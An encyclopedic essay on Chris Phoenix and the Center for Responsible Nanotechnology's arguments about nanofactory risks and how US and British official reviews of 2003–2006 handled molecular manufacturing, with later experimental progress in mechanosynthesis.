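# Chris Phoenix and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology on official reviews of molecular manufacturing, 2003–2006

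## Molecular manufacturing and the risks Phoenix saw in it

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building products from molecules, using programmable machines that control where each chemical reaction happens. Nobody has yet built such a system. Eric Drexler described its benefits and dangers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and worked out the chemistry and engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Between 2003 and 2006, the US Congress and the leading scientific academies of Britain and the United States all examined nanotechnology. Chris Phoenix argued that they studied nanoparticles and neglected molecular manufacturing, which he expected to bring far larger risks.

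Phoenix and Mike Treder, a business professional, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002. Treder was its president. Phoenix, an inventor and a writer on nanomedicine and nanomanufacturing, directed its research and described CRN's role as primarily educational. CRN depended entirely on small grants and individual donations.

### What a nanofactory would be

Most of what is called nanotechnology is nanoscale technology, meaning materials and devices with features of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as particles and coatings. In *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix called this "structural" nanotechnology and judged its risks comparable to those of other materials science. Molecular manufacturing, which he then called "molecular nanotechnology", would produce working machines and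 whole manufacturing systems. He kept to this distinction in *Time and Nanotech*, a letter to *The Scientist*, where he agreed with an essayist that ordinary ethical tools were good enough for near-term nanoscale technology. He objected only to going further and ignoring molecular manufacturing.

In self-assembly, molecules form a structure through random motion and selective binding, without a machine placing them. DNA and folding proteins do this in every cell. The attraction, according to Ruhr University Bochum's project description *MP 2*, is that trillions of molecular processes can run at once. The drawback is that the designer has to build the plan into the parts themselves. In molecular manufacturing, a machine would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, a step chemists call mechanosynthesis. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures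 on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) define it as positioning and orienting chemical species in three dimensions to direct bond formation, without relying on heat, light or electronic excitation.

The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by following genetic instructions, falls somewhere between the two, and Phoenix relied on it in his argument. He wrote in the letter that a system "not much better than a ribosome" could revolutionise several fields. This is a fair argument that programmable molecular construction is possible in some form, but a weaker one for the diamond-like machinery Drexler had in mind. Phoenix conceded that nobody knew what range of products a nanoscale chemical system could make.

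Drexler's early writing centred on the assembler, a tiny programmable machine that builds objects molecule by molecule and can copy itself. Phoenix thought a single assembler would be of little use, because it could make only very small things, and that the nanofactory was what mattered. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) describes a nanofactory as a box about the size of a microwave oven, with enormous numbers of molecular tools fixed in place inside. The tools would make blocks roughly 1,000 atoms on a side, or a billion atoms each, smaller than a bacterium but big enough to hold a motor or a computer. Simple robotics would join the blocks into progressively bigger ones until they formed a finished product, a process Phoenix and Treder called convergent assembly. The possible products include a second nanofactory.

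### From a self-copying factory to a first strike

Phoenix's risk argument starts from that last property. If each factory makes one copy of itself in every period *T*, one factory becomes 2 to the power *t*/*T* factories after a time *t*. GiveWell's interview notes, *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), record his example that a factory that copies itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month. Thirty daily doublings give 2^30, or 1,073,741,824 factories, while an ordinary plant that turned out one machine a day would have made thirty machines. Phoenix and Treder also cited Drexler's figure of one hour for a tabletop factory to duplicate itself. At that rate, reaching a billion takes thirty hours.

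The formula holds only if raw material and power never run short. If each factory weighs ten kilograms, a billion of them need about ten million tonnes of feedstock delivered to the right places, half of it on the last day. Supply would slow the doubling well before the thirtieth round. But Phoenix's argument did not depend on reaching a billion, because twenty doublings already give a million factories, each able to make other things.

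Nanofactories could also make weapons. Once factories cost no more than any other product, the capital cost of manufacturing nearly vanishes. In 2003 Phoenix expected even a primitive nanofactory to turn a design file into a product within hours, so engineers could design, build, test and redesign weapons faster than any arms industry has. He asked readers to imagine a million unmanned aircraft with on-board pattern matching. In 2014 he mentioned mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance, and objects that concentrate sunlight to change a local climate.

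Fast development would make it harder for rivals to observe one another and predict what the other side will have next year. A country with a temporary lead could make it decisive, and would know that the lead might not last. Phoenix thought this would tempt it to strike first, perhaps by wrecking a rival's technical base before the rival had nanofactories of its own. He doubted that nuclear-style deterrence would hold, because attacks and defences would be too varied and change too quickly for anyone to calculate the result. Mark Gubrud had made a similar case in a paper, archived by the Foresight Institute, that Phoenix and Treder called the best on the topic. Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but that self-replicating production would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable.

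Phoenix thought a first strike would likely lead either to global domination, with the victor denying the technology to everyone else, or to a series of increasingly destructive wars. He also listed many lesser dangers, including cheap surveillance, microscopic litter, black markets and the collapse of whole industries. The arms race remained a leading concern for CRN. In *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, Treder (2006) gave his own five-part account of what the group meant by "responsible", listing precautions against an arms race first and preventing a monopoly second.

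Phoenix's argument is conditional throughout, and it depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that nanofactories would favour attack over defence, which he inferred from the scale, number and variety of possible weapons. This is a judgement about machines nobody has designed, and the 2014 notes list it among the open questions. The second is that a full nanofactory would follow the first assembler in "well under a year", which he based on his own work on designing a nanofactory in advance. If that stage took ten years instead, rivals would have time to notice and catch up, and no country would get the sudden lead that makes a first strike tempting.

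### Why grey goo came lower on the list

The popular fear about nanotechnology in those years was grey goo, free-roaming machines that copy themselves by consuming the natural environment. Phoenix ranked it below deliberate misuse, mostly for practical reasons, and he and Drexler argued for the same ranking in their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. A nanofactory is bolted together, plugged in and fed with prepared chemicals. To turn one into grey goo, someone would have to shrink it and make it mobile, do the same for the equipment that processes its feedstock, and fit each machine with a small, efficient computer. They would also have to add a system for harvesting raw material and keep the result too small to clean up easily. All that work would serve no practical purpose, and none of it is needed to make weapons. CRN warned in a statement carried by Nanotechnology Now that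 focusing on grey goo left more urgent security issues unexplored.

Phoenix never called it impossible. In 2003 he wrote that terrorists, saboteurs or irresponsible hobbyists might release such machines, and that they could do more damage than invasive species because they would have no natural enemies. In 2014 he still thought someone would probably try to make them eventually.

### The controlled nanofactory

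In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, which CRN published in January 2003 and revised that December, Phoenix and Treder proposed reducing these risks by regulating manufacturing capacity and products separately. Earlier writers had treated regulation as a single scale from a total ban to no restriction at all. A car made in a nanofactory can't turn into grey goo any more than a steel car can, so the factory itself needs the strict rules, and most products could go through the kind of safety approval already used for cars and medicines.

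Phoenix and Treder considered a nanofactory limited to a fixed library of safe designs, but they found it too restrictive and thought someone could take it apart and reprogram it. They preferred one that needed permission from a central controller for every job. It would accept only designs with a valid cryptographic signature, and it would permanently disable itself if it lost its connection. Inventors could freely combine the billion-atom blocks, provided no block contained machinery for doing chemistry on molecules. Even children could then design robots, but nobody would gain the means to build an unrestricted factory. Because every copy would inherit the restrictions, households everywhere could own a nanofactory. Phoenix and Treder thought wide distribution would itself improve safety, since people who already had a nanofactory would have less reason to build or steal an uncontrolled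 one.

A single failure could undo the scheme. Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that anyone who found a way to make unapproved products could build an unrestricted nanofactory and hand out copies, but they thought the controls could be made "virtually unbreakable". The plan would also restrain criminals and careless owners better than governments. A state with its own programme would leave the controls out, and Phoenix feared states most. To address this, he suggested in the article for the Federation of American Scientists that a single international development effort might be the safest course, if nations could be restrained from running their own programmes.

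### The forecast, and the technology in 2026

In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix called timing a major variable in assessing the risks. In 2003 Phoenix wrote that there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take as little as ten years. He guessed that a successful programme would at that time need billions of dollars and several years, but that a decade later $100 million might be enough.

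The ten years given as a possibility ended in 2013, and the three decades end in 2033. The nanofactory is still a long-term goal, according to Ventura (2026) in *Engines of Creation at 40*.

The work closest to what Phoenix had in mind comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with Canadian government funding. Its researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, whose work on assemblers Phoenix cited in 2003. They have inverted the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally scans a flat surface with a sharp tip. Tall molecules standing on a surface serve as the tips, and a flat silicon chip that moves above them serves as the building site. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement to pull chosen hydrogen atoms off the chip simply by bringing the chip and molecules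 together, with the voltage set to zero.

In May 2026 Cowie and colleagues went from removing atoms to adding them. They first used voltage pulses to strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving a reactive spot. Then they switched the voltage off and lowered the chip towards a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each try. The carbon bonded to the silicon, and the pair stayed on the chip when they drew it back. They wrote an X of 18 carbon atoms this way, and stacked one pair on another to make four-carbon chains. They worked at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. Single placements worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The hardest step, finishing a second chain beside the first to make an eight-atom pattern, worked in 27 of 32. Multiplying the success rates of the pattern's four steps gives about a 70% chance of completing the whole sequence correctly.

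Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, showed that results depend heavily on the design of the tool molecule. Their first tool deposited carbon on bare silicon in only 107 of 197 interactions. A second tool, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of a germanium atom, removed silicon every time, 63 out of 63 at 4 kelvin and 100 out of 100 at 77 kelvin. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence, cutting an L shape. They describe such methods as a prerequisite for "eventual" manufactured products, which do still seem distant.

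These are advances along the route Phoenix described, but most of it remains. A single block in his nanofactory would hold a billion atoms, while the X has 18. Phoenix and Treder repeated Drexler's estimate that failure rates could fall below one in a quadrillion, but the best carbon placement so far fails about 3% of the time. Each carbon transfer also uses up a tool molecule, so the operators have to switch to a new one, and the apparatus does not make parts for another apparatus.

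Other lines of research are further from a nanofactory or have a different goal. *Gold-Silver Tracks Steer Nanovehicles Along Defined Paths* (Jain, 2026) reports simulations of molecular "nanocars" on gold tracks. The tracks guide the nanocars, but they still move by diffusion. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have an AI system that moves individual molecules into place, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £50 million on a programme, described in ARIA's *Universal Fabricators*, in which 11 teams will try to use proteins as tools for assembling inorganic materials. This approach is closer to Phoenix's ribosome than to Drexler's machinery. Progress would have to accelerate very sharply for the 2033 date to hold.

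### What Phoenix had changed his mind about by 2014

The 2014 interview was part of a philanthropic investigation into whether molecular manufacturing could cause a global catastrophe. By then, Phoenix estimated worldwide spending on the technology at around $1 million a year, excluding any secret project. His account of the danger had hardly changed since 2003, but his view of the safest way to develop the technology had reversed.

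He described two paths. In the first, a government runs a secret crash programme like the Manhattan Project, developing the component technologies in parallel and preparing designs in advance. He thought this could take as little as ten years from the start and might give no warning, because the programme would not need the top physicists and chemists whose silence outsiders would notice. In the second, hobbyists and academics develop the technology publicly and piece by piece, probably starting from DNA self-assembly. Phoenix now considered this path safer because it lacked the military element, gave society time to adjust, and made it less likely that one country would get far enough ahead to set off the arms race he feared.

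The change fits his own argument, since he had always treated a sudden lead as the greatest danger. It is harder to reconcile with his 2003 warning that independent programmes would multiply the risks, because development by an open community of amateurs is highly independent. Phoenix seems to have recognised this difficulty. He suggested that a private funder convene experts to check his and others' analyses, and to decide whether the technology was too dangerous to pursue even if it were developed publicly.

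## The US nanotechnology act of 2003 and its study of self-assembly

The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) coordinates nanotechnology research across US federal agencies. President Clinton launched it in January 2000, and an act of Congress gave it a basis in law in 2003. Federal spending on the field had risen from $116 million in 1997 to $770 million in 2003, according to *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006), and the act authorised another $3.7 billion for 2005 to 2008. The act also told the National Research Council (NRC), the working arm of the US National Academies, to review the programme regularly and to include two special studies in its first review. One was to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" is feasible. The House of Representatives' version of the act had called for a study of molecular manufacturing instead.

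### How the wording changed

Representative David Wu of Oregon proposed the original study at a committee meeting on 1 May 2003, and his colleagues accepted it by voice vote, according to the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). It became Section 8(b) of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), under the title "Study on Molecular Manufacturing". The National Academy of Sciences would have had three years to describe the state of the technology, identify the main scientific and technical barriers, and review research that might help overcome them. It would also have had to seek a consensus, "insofar as possible", on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If so, it was to estimate when molecular manufacturing might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research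 agenda.

The Senate committee's bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2003) for 18 November, provided for an NRC review every three years but no feasibility study. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed on a common version. The Senate passed it on 18 November, the House passed it two days later, and President Bush signed it on 3 December.

The result is Section 5(b) of the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2023, a compilation of the law with later amendments). The drafters kept the House's phrase "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale" and added "molecular self-assembly for" before it. They dropped everything else, including the list of barriers, the estimate of timing and the research agenda.

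So the final act left out a study that the House had wanted but included one that the Senate committee had not requested. A compromise between them could easily have produced this result, but that doesn't explain why the negotiators chose self-assembly.

The new wording made the study's question much easier to answer. In 2003 chemists still disagreed about whether machines could build things by placing molecules, and Drexler and the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley published a debate about it two days before Bush signed the act. But nobody disputed that molecules can assemble themselves. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, compared the new study to one on whether integrated circuits are feasible. The science writer Philip Ball called the feasibility of self-assembly "demonstrably beyond question". Adam Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis, thought the change made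 the study useless.

That last judgement is a little too strong. It was reasonable to ask how far self-assembly could go, because molecules that arrange themselves into a simple structure are a long way from a method for manufacturing working devices. The question was also relevant to Phoenix's subject, since he later thought that public development of molecular manufacturing would probably start from DNA self-assembly. But a study of self-assembly alone could not establish whether a programmable machine can put reactive molecules where its designer wants them, or whether such machines could build a factory.

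The House version also had a weakness, because it never defined molecular manufacturing. Taken alone, its opening sentence about making materials and devices at the molecular scale could describe much of ordinary chemistry. The follow-up questions would have made it harder for a panel to limit its study to that.

### Phoenix's objection

Rawstern (2003), the editor of the website Nanotechnology Now, included Phoenix's response in *Molecular Nanotechnology*, a collection of comments dated 9 December. Phoenix called the act "great for nanoscale technology" but wrote that it "deliberately excludes" the study of molecular manufacturing. He described self-assembly as a much more limited technology whose name was "similar enough to fool people". He argued that nobody could judge the impact of molecular manufacturing without studying it, and that the country needed to know what the technology could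 do and when it could arrive. He thought the House version could have supplied the answers, and that trying to suppress discussion could be dangerous.

There is decent evidence that the name confused people. Reynolds knew the difference between self-assembly and self-replication but still guessed that Congress meant a study of self-replicating molecular systems. Ball reported that some readers took the clause, mistakenly in his view, as a challenge to Drexler's supporters to prove their case. A press release carried in SpaceNews' *Technology could create $1 trillion global market* described the final bill as "almost identical to the House version", so anyone relying on it would have missed the change. None of this shows that the drafters chose the phrase to mislead, and Phoenix did not quite accuse them of it.

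Phoenix was probably too confident about what the House study would have achieved. Drexler and Smalley were so far apart that a panel might well have failed to agree. Phoenix also wanted to know what the technology could do and when, while the House had first posed the more basic question of whether it could work at all. Still, even a divided panel would have had to set out the barriers and the relevant research, which would have given Congress something better than the competing forecasts of advocates and critics.

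### The NanoBusiness Alliance and its motives

The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for nanotechnology companies, had objected to the House study. Its executive vice president, Nathan Tinker, described the objection to the journalist Howard Lovy, whose account Rawstern quotes. In the autumn of 2003, Alliance leaders told the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, that the House bill contained a troublesome section on molecular manufacturing and "self-replicating nanoscale machines". They argued that the government should concentrate on areas with "relatively demonstrable market potential in the next 15 years or so" for a better return on its investment.

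This has held up well as a view about where to spend research money, since no company was selling a nanofactory by 2018, fifteen years after 2003. It is a weaker argument against a feasibility study, which would have cost very little next to $3.7 billion. Phoenix forecast that molecular manufacturing would take ten to thirty years, so it could have arrived either within the Alliance's period or after it, and estimating the date was part of what the House wanted the academy to do.

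Mark Modzelewski, the Alliance's executive director, was much ruder. He wrote that "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits" and others had invented "an elaborate fantasy" in which a "devious cabal" removed molecular manufacturing research from the bill. He emailed Reynolds, calling his articles "nutty diatribes" and Drexler's writings "comic relief". His one serious point was that the industry was already studying the health and environmental effects of its materials and didn't want that work mixed up with what he considered science fiction. Phoenix replied in his December statement that two decades of careful research by Drexler and others could not be dismissed with name-calling. Phoenix was right that Modzelewski offered no technical argument in these exchanges.

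Keiper noticed that Tinker had already admitted the approach to McCain's staff. The critics had not imagined the episode, although a trade association lobbying a senator's office does not amount to a conspiracy.

Phoenix's claim that the exclusion was deliberate is fairly well supported. Tinker spoke for the organisation that did the lobbying and had no obvious reason to invent the story. The drafters also removed "molecular manufacturing" from a list of safety topics in the House bill, which makes an accident unlikely. And Senator Ron Wyden, a sponsor of the Senate bill, told his colleagues that the Alliance supported the final text. But no public document shows that McCain's staff acted because of the Alliance, or who chose the words "molecular self-assembly". The Alliance did not get everything it wanted, because self-replicating machines stayed in the act.

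According to GiveWell's notes, which paraphrase him, Phoenix thought in 2014 that many leaders of the field, including those at the NNI and the Alliance, had turned against molecular manufacturing because they worried that its perceived risks would lead policymakers to cut nanotechnology funding generally. He also said that scientists who worked on it had career difficulties partly because many people doubted it was possible.

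The fear Phoenix described did exist. Fisher and Mahajan quote a 2002 warning by Altmann and Gubrud that exaggerated public fears could end up "undercutting support for nanotechnology funding". During the dispute, Reynolds similarly suggested that businesses were afraid "spooky" discussions would get in the way of selling products. But Phoenix and Reynolds were both critics inferring what their opponents thought. Tinker's stated reason was return on investment, and the evidence of lobbying concerns the Alliance, not the NNI. Phoenix's explanation also doesn't fit his dates well, because he said the career difficulties began in the mid-1990s, several years before there was an NNI whose leaders could worry about its budget.

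### What the rest of the act covers

The rest of the act fits Phoenix's broader charge of neglect less well than Section 5(b) does.

Section 2(b)(10) requires the national programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns while the technology is still developing, in particular the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The programme must set up research on societal concerns, publicise the results, and combine this research with the technical work as far as possible. Its interdisciplinary research centres must include work on societal concerns. The programme must also hold regular public discussions, for instance through citizens' panels.

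Section 5(c) comes closer to Phoenix's worries. It orders a one-time NRC study of whether "responsible development" needs standards, guidelines or strategies. The study has to cover at least these topics:

- self-replicating machines or devices at the nanoscale
- what happens if someone releases such machines into the natural environment
- encryption
- defensive technologies
- enhancing human intelligence with nanotechnology
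- using nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence

Representative Brad Sherman of California had proposed this study at the same committee meeting as Wu's. In the House debate on 7 May, reported in the Congressional Record (2003), he compared nanotechnology to nuclear fission. He said that Einstein and others had written to President Roosevelt about fission in 1939, and that within a decade the world had to deal with more than one nuclear-armed country. He did not expect the hardest questions about nanotechnology to arise before 2010, but he thought society would need more than a decade to work out how to answer them. Phoenix made a similar argument for starting early.

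The final act even brought Sherman's study forward. The House had allowed six years, while the negotiators put it in the first NRC review, which Fisher and Mahajan say was due by 10 June 2005. (The NRC published it in 2006.)

Congress therefore did address self-replication and the need for defences. The list also includes encryption, which was relevant to Phoenix and Treder's proposal for a nanofactory that accepts only cryptographically signed designs, although the act doesn't explain why the topic is there. The main omission is that Congress asked what rules self-replicating machines might need without asking whether anyone could build them, or when. The list also gives more attention to grey goo, which Phoenix considered a lesser danger, than to war. It doesn't mention an arms race or a first strike, and the closest item is defensive technologies. The negotiators deleted the topic "distribution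 of molecular manufacturing development". The House bill didn't define that phrase, but it could have led a panel to ask which countries would get the technology and how quickly.

Congress paid attention to social questions, though much of that attention went to matters other than molecular manufacturing. The House debate centred on nanotechnology's possible effects on society, according to *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), a news report from the American Institute of Physics. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said in that debate that some concerns seemed to belong to science fiction, and contrasted them with "very real issues" about tiny particles. The House Committee on Science also singled out the possible toxicity of nanoparticles, but its report asked for research on long-term forecasts and "molecular assembly technologies" too. In the Senate, John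 Sununu called the possible dangers "remote and avoidable" and thought the bill gave them too much emphasis.

Sherman and a colleague proposed reserving at least 5% of the House bill's funding, or about $118 million over three years, for research on social and ethical implications, but the committee voted the proposal down. Fisher and Mahajan thought the act could turn out to be either a new way of developing technology or a rhetorical gesture meant to get rapid development past a wary public, depending on how the agencies carried it out.

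### CRN and the National Science Foundation's 2004 meeting

The act authorised more money for the National Science Foundation (NSF) than for any other agency. In June 2004 the NSF brought together science policy representatives from 25 countries and the European Union to discuss how to develop nanotechnology "in a responsible manner". CRN complained that the resulting report covered only near-term nanoscale technology, such as nanoparticles.

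Most of the complaint came from Treder, who accused the foundation in *NSF Misses the Point on Nanotechnology* of a "systematic failure" to deal with the most important issues. He called the report "a big distraction" whose answers were "worse than wrong" because they were off-topic. As an example, he cited a passage on whether nanotechnology would be continuous or disruptive, which turned into a discussion of the unusual properties of matter at the nanoscale. He thought the disruption would come from molecular manufacturing.

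Phoenix's contribution was shorter and milder. He said molecular manufacturing was "an inevitable consequence of advanced nanotechnology" and that the NSF report did not acknowledge this. He also said people needed to prepare for revolutionary changes as well as incremental ones like new nanoparticles.

Calling molecular manufacturing "inevitable" was a strong claim, since only a year earlier the House had wanted the academy to examine whether it was feasible. Officials who were less certain had good reason to discuss nanoparticles, which were already in sunscreens. But they had less reason to leave molecular manufacturing out of a discussion of responsible development altogether, because Congress had just ordered a study of the standards that self-replicating machines might need.

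## The British academies' report of 2004

In June 2003, several months before Congress passed the act, the British government commissioned its own review from the Royal Society (the national academy of sciences) and the Royal Academy of Engineering. It asked them to define nanotechnology, summarise the science, look ahead to future uses, and identify effects on health, the environment and society that might require new regulation. It also asked them to say, where possible, when the most far-reaching applications might arrive. Phoenix and Treder both submitted written evidence. The academies published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, on 29 July 2004.

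The academies were mainly concerned about nanoparticles and nanotubes, especially loose ones that people might inhale or absorb through the skin. They wanted British and European law to treat these as new chemicals, which would require new safety tests. They also wanted an independent scientific committee to approve nanoparticles before companies put them in products such as cosmetics. They saw no need for a ban and concluded that most nanotechnology posed no new risks.

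The first news stories had the same emphasis. *Britain balances science, economics, perception* (2004), a round-up on Howard Lovy's blog NanoBot, quotes the BBC, Reuters, New Scientist and others on nanoparticles and regulation. It includes nothing from CRN, and it is unclear whether Phoenix responded publicly to the report that summer.

### Annex D's case against the assembler

The academies dealt with self-copying machines in an appendix, Annex D. They had good reason to, because grey goo had triggered much of the public's doubt about nanotechnology, as Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, wrote in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. The annex therefore concerns the machine in the grey goo scenario, Drexler's tiny self-copying assembler of 1986.

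Two of the objections came from Smalley. A reaction depends on the positions of many atoms around the spot where a new bond forms, so Smalley thought a machine would need many fingers to control them all. He thought that the fingers, which are made of atoms too, would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. The academies called this the problem of "thick fingers". (Smalley's own term was "fat fingers", according to the introduction to *Drexler Smalley Debate*.) His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom that bonds to a finger firmly enough to travel with it may stay there when the machine tries to put it down.

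The academies took an objection about energy from George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist. Making and breaking strong bonds takes a lot of power for such a small robot, and a free-roaming one would have to get that power from its surroundings. Thermal motion was another difficulty, since at room temperature the surrounding molecules would constantly knock the robot and its arm about.

Finally, the academies found no funded research aimed at building such machines, and they advised regulators to attend to more pressing matters. The lack of research was good evidence that self-copying robots were not about to appear, but much weaker evidence that nobody could ever build them, since a subject that leading scientists dismiss will attract little money. The advice was sensible for officials who approve cosmetics or set limits on workplace dust. But Phoenix worried most about an arms race, which chemicals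 regulators were not responsible for preventing.

ETC Group (2004), a campaigning organisation that had called for a moratorium on nanotechnology two years earlier, also thought the academies had dismissed self-replication too easily. Living cells already copy themselves, and researchers were starting to combine biological parts with artificial ones, so the group thought it contradictory to treat genetic modification as a separate subject. This is a reasonable point about hybrid organisms, but it doesn't support Phoenix's case much, because his nanofactory has no living parts.

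### What a nanofactory changes

Phoenix and Drexler's "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" appeared in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology* on 9 June 2004, seven weeks before the academies' report. They argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming replicators, and that a nanofactory, unlike an organism, would not mutate bit by bit. Governments could therefore prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-copying machine without giving up the technology.

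The publicity made this sound like a confession. According to a press text reproduced in *Gray Goo Who?* (2004), Drexler "admits that self-replicating machines are not vital", and Jones also presented it as something Drexler had only recently declared. The change was real but fairly narrow. Phoenix and Drexler had dropped the idea that each tiny machine should copy itself independently, but a nanofactory could still build a second nanofactory on command, which is why the title of their paper includes the word "exponential". They thus kept the rapid doubling on which Phoenix's argument about weapons depended.

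In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) described the non-replicating design as simpler and more efficient, and complained that fears of grey goo had diverted attention from research and "strategic competition issues". CRN was still trying to correct the popular picture the following March. In *Nanobots Not Needed*, Treder (2005) told journalists that runaway nanobots were not part of modern plans for molecular manufacturing.

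The paper answers Annex D quite well on grey goo, but only partly on physics. A robot loose in a field has to find its own power, but a nanofactory plugs into the mains, so energy supply stops being a serious problem. Heat is still a problem. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If placing each one wastes one electronvolt, less than a third of the energy in a carbon–carbon bond, building a kilogram of product would release about 8 million joules. Over an hour, that is 2.2 kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle uses. But a ten-kilogram factory that copied itself in an hour, the rate Drexler had suggested, would give off 22 kilowatts inside a box the size of a microwave oven. It would need very good cooling or a slower schedule.

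Moving the tools into a factory does not answer Smalley's objection about fingers, because the tools still have to do chemistry. Drexler answered that objection separately in the 2003 debate, saying that his machines would not have fingers of the kind Smalley described. A tool would carry a reactive molecule to the right place, and the reaction itself would make the transfer, much as it does in an enzyme. In *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, he dismissed as a myth the picture of contraptions that "grab and juggle atoms using fat, sticky fingers".

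Experiments now give him limited support. Cowie and colleagues usually got their carbon to stay on the silicon, and they needed no second finger to hold the neighbouring atoms. So neither of Smalley's objections rules out this kind of chemistry in general. Stickiness is still a practical problem, as Blue and colleagues found with their unreliable first tool. For each new reaction, researchers will probably have to find a tool that holds on and lets go at the right moments.

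Thermal motion is also a problem inside a factory, but here there is a formula for it. If a tool behaves like a spring of stiffness *s*, its tip wanders from its intended position by a typical distance of

√(*kT*/*s*)

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Drexler's solution in *Nanosystems* was to make everything stiff. At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Make it a hundred times floppier and the distance grows to 0.2 nanometres, longer than the bond itself. So thermal motion is a serious objection to a soft, protein-like arm that has to place single atoms, and a weaker one to a rigid arm. Cold helps too. At 4 kelvin, where Cowie and colleagues did their work, the distance is about a ninth of its room-temperature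 value. A factory in somebody's kitchen would not have that advantage.

### Jones on surfaces and soft machines

Jones's criticisms are more damaging to Phoenix than Annex D is, because most of them apply to a fixed factory as much as to a roaming robot. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a summary of his views, he said that functional machines could work at the level of single molecules, and pointed to cells, as Drexler had done in 1986. But he objected to building such machines like ordinary machinery, with rigid gears and bearings.

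Nearly all of a very small part is close to its surface, and surfaces at this scale attract one another strongly, so parts that should slide past each other may stick. When they do slide, friction turns motion into heat. The atoms at a freshly made surface have lost some of their neighbours and often shift into a new arrangement, so a part may not keep its designed shape. Constant thermal motion also makes it hard to maintain exact clearances between moving parts. Biological machines work under these conditions because they are flexible and use thermal motion to move and assemble themselves. Jones thought engineers should copy that approach.

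Phoenix responded on CRN's blog by asking Jones why life had never evolved to make graphite, given that it is very strong and that chemists had made graphite sheets of more than 200 carbon atoms in solution. If evolution had failed to produce something so useful, its solutions might not be the best available. Jones replied in *If biology is so smart* that he didn't think biology had solved all its problems optimally. That weakens any argument that engineers must imitate cells, but sticking and friction would still affect a graphite machine, whether or not one had ever evolved.

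Phoenix and Jones also disagreed about Jones's slogan "Matter is not digital". A copied computer file works the same way on any suitable machine, but an atom's behaviour depends on the atoms around it, so a design that looks valid on a screen may fall apart or rearrange itself when built. Phoenix tried to rebut the slogan on the CRN blog. Jones replied in *Quotations for the week* that he wanted people to think less about how a nanofactory would make things and more about how the products would work. This was a fair request, because Phoenix's risk argument needed the products to include motors, computers and weapons, and he admitted that nobody knew how wide the range of products would be.

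### Drexler's complaint and Moriarty's reply

Drexler objected to the academies' report nine months after it came out, in *Engines of Distortion*, a short letter to Lovy's blog (Drexler 2005). He was responding to a remark by Lord Broers, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, that nobody knew how to build a machine of any size that could copy itself unaided. Drexler called Broers one of a "parade of denialists" who discussed obsolete scenarios and ignored all research since 1990. He added that the report "twice misstates my views, citing publications in which I state the opposite". Phoenix did not sign the letter.

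Drexler did not name the two passages or the publications, so his readers could not easily check the claim. His broader point about obsolete scenarios fits Annex D fairly well, because the annex centres on a machine from his 1986 book.

The Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, who had previously discussed the subject with Phoenix, replied below the letter. He quoted Drexler's statement in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern", and asked whether this too was an obsolete scenario. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler has since pointed to his statement in the same book that molecular nanotechnology "will not be able to build everything that could exist", and has described "atom by atom" construction as a technically inaccurate popularisation. The two statements from the book don't strictly contradict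 each other, but "virtually any stable pattern" is still an enormous claim, and critics who attacked it were responding to a position he had taken.

Moriarty distinguished what was possible from what anyone knew how to do. He thought the claim that molecular manufacturing could make virtually anything was plainly wrong, because the vast majority of cut surfaces rearrange themselves. He did not rule it out for a small set of well-chosen materials, and said Jones took a similar view. He was harsher about practicality. Nobody had carried out even one step of mechanosynthesis with a molecular tool of the kind described in *Nanosystems*. He thought a laboratory could already attempt the simplest step, pulling off a hydrogen atom, but only at a rate of one reaction a day or a week. Only one experimental proposal existed, from Freitas and colleagues, and reviewers had found it lacking in key areas.

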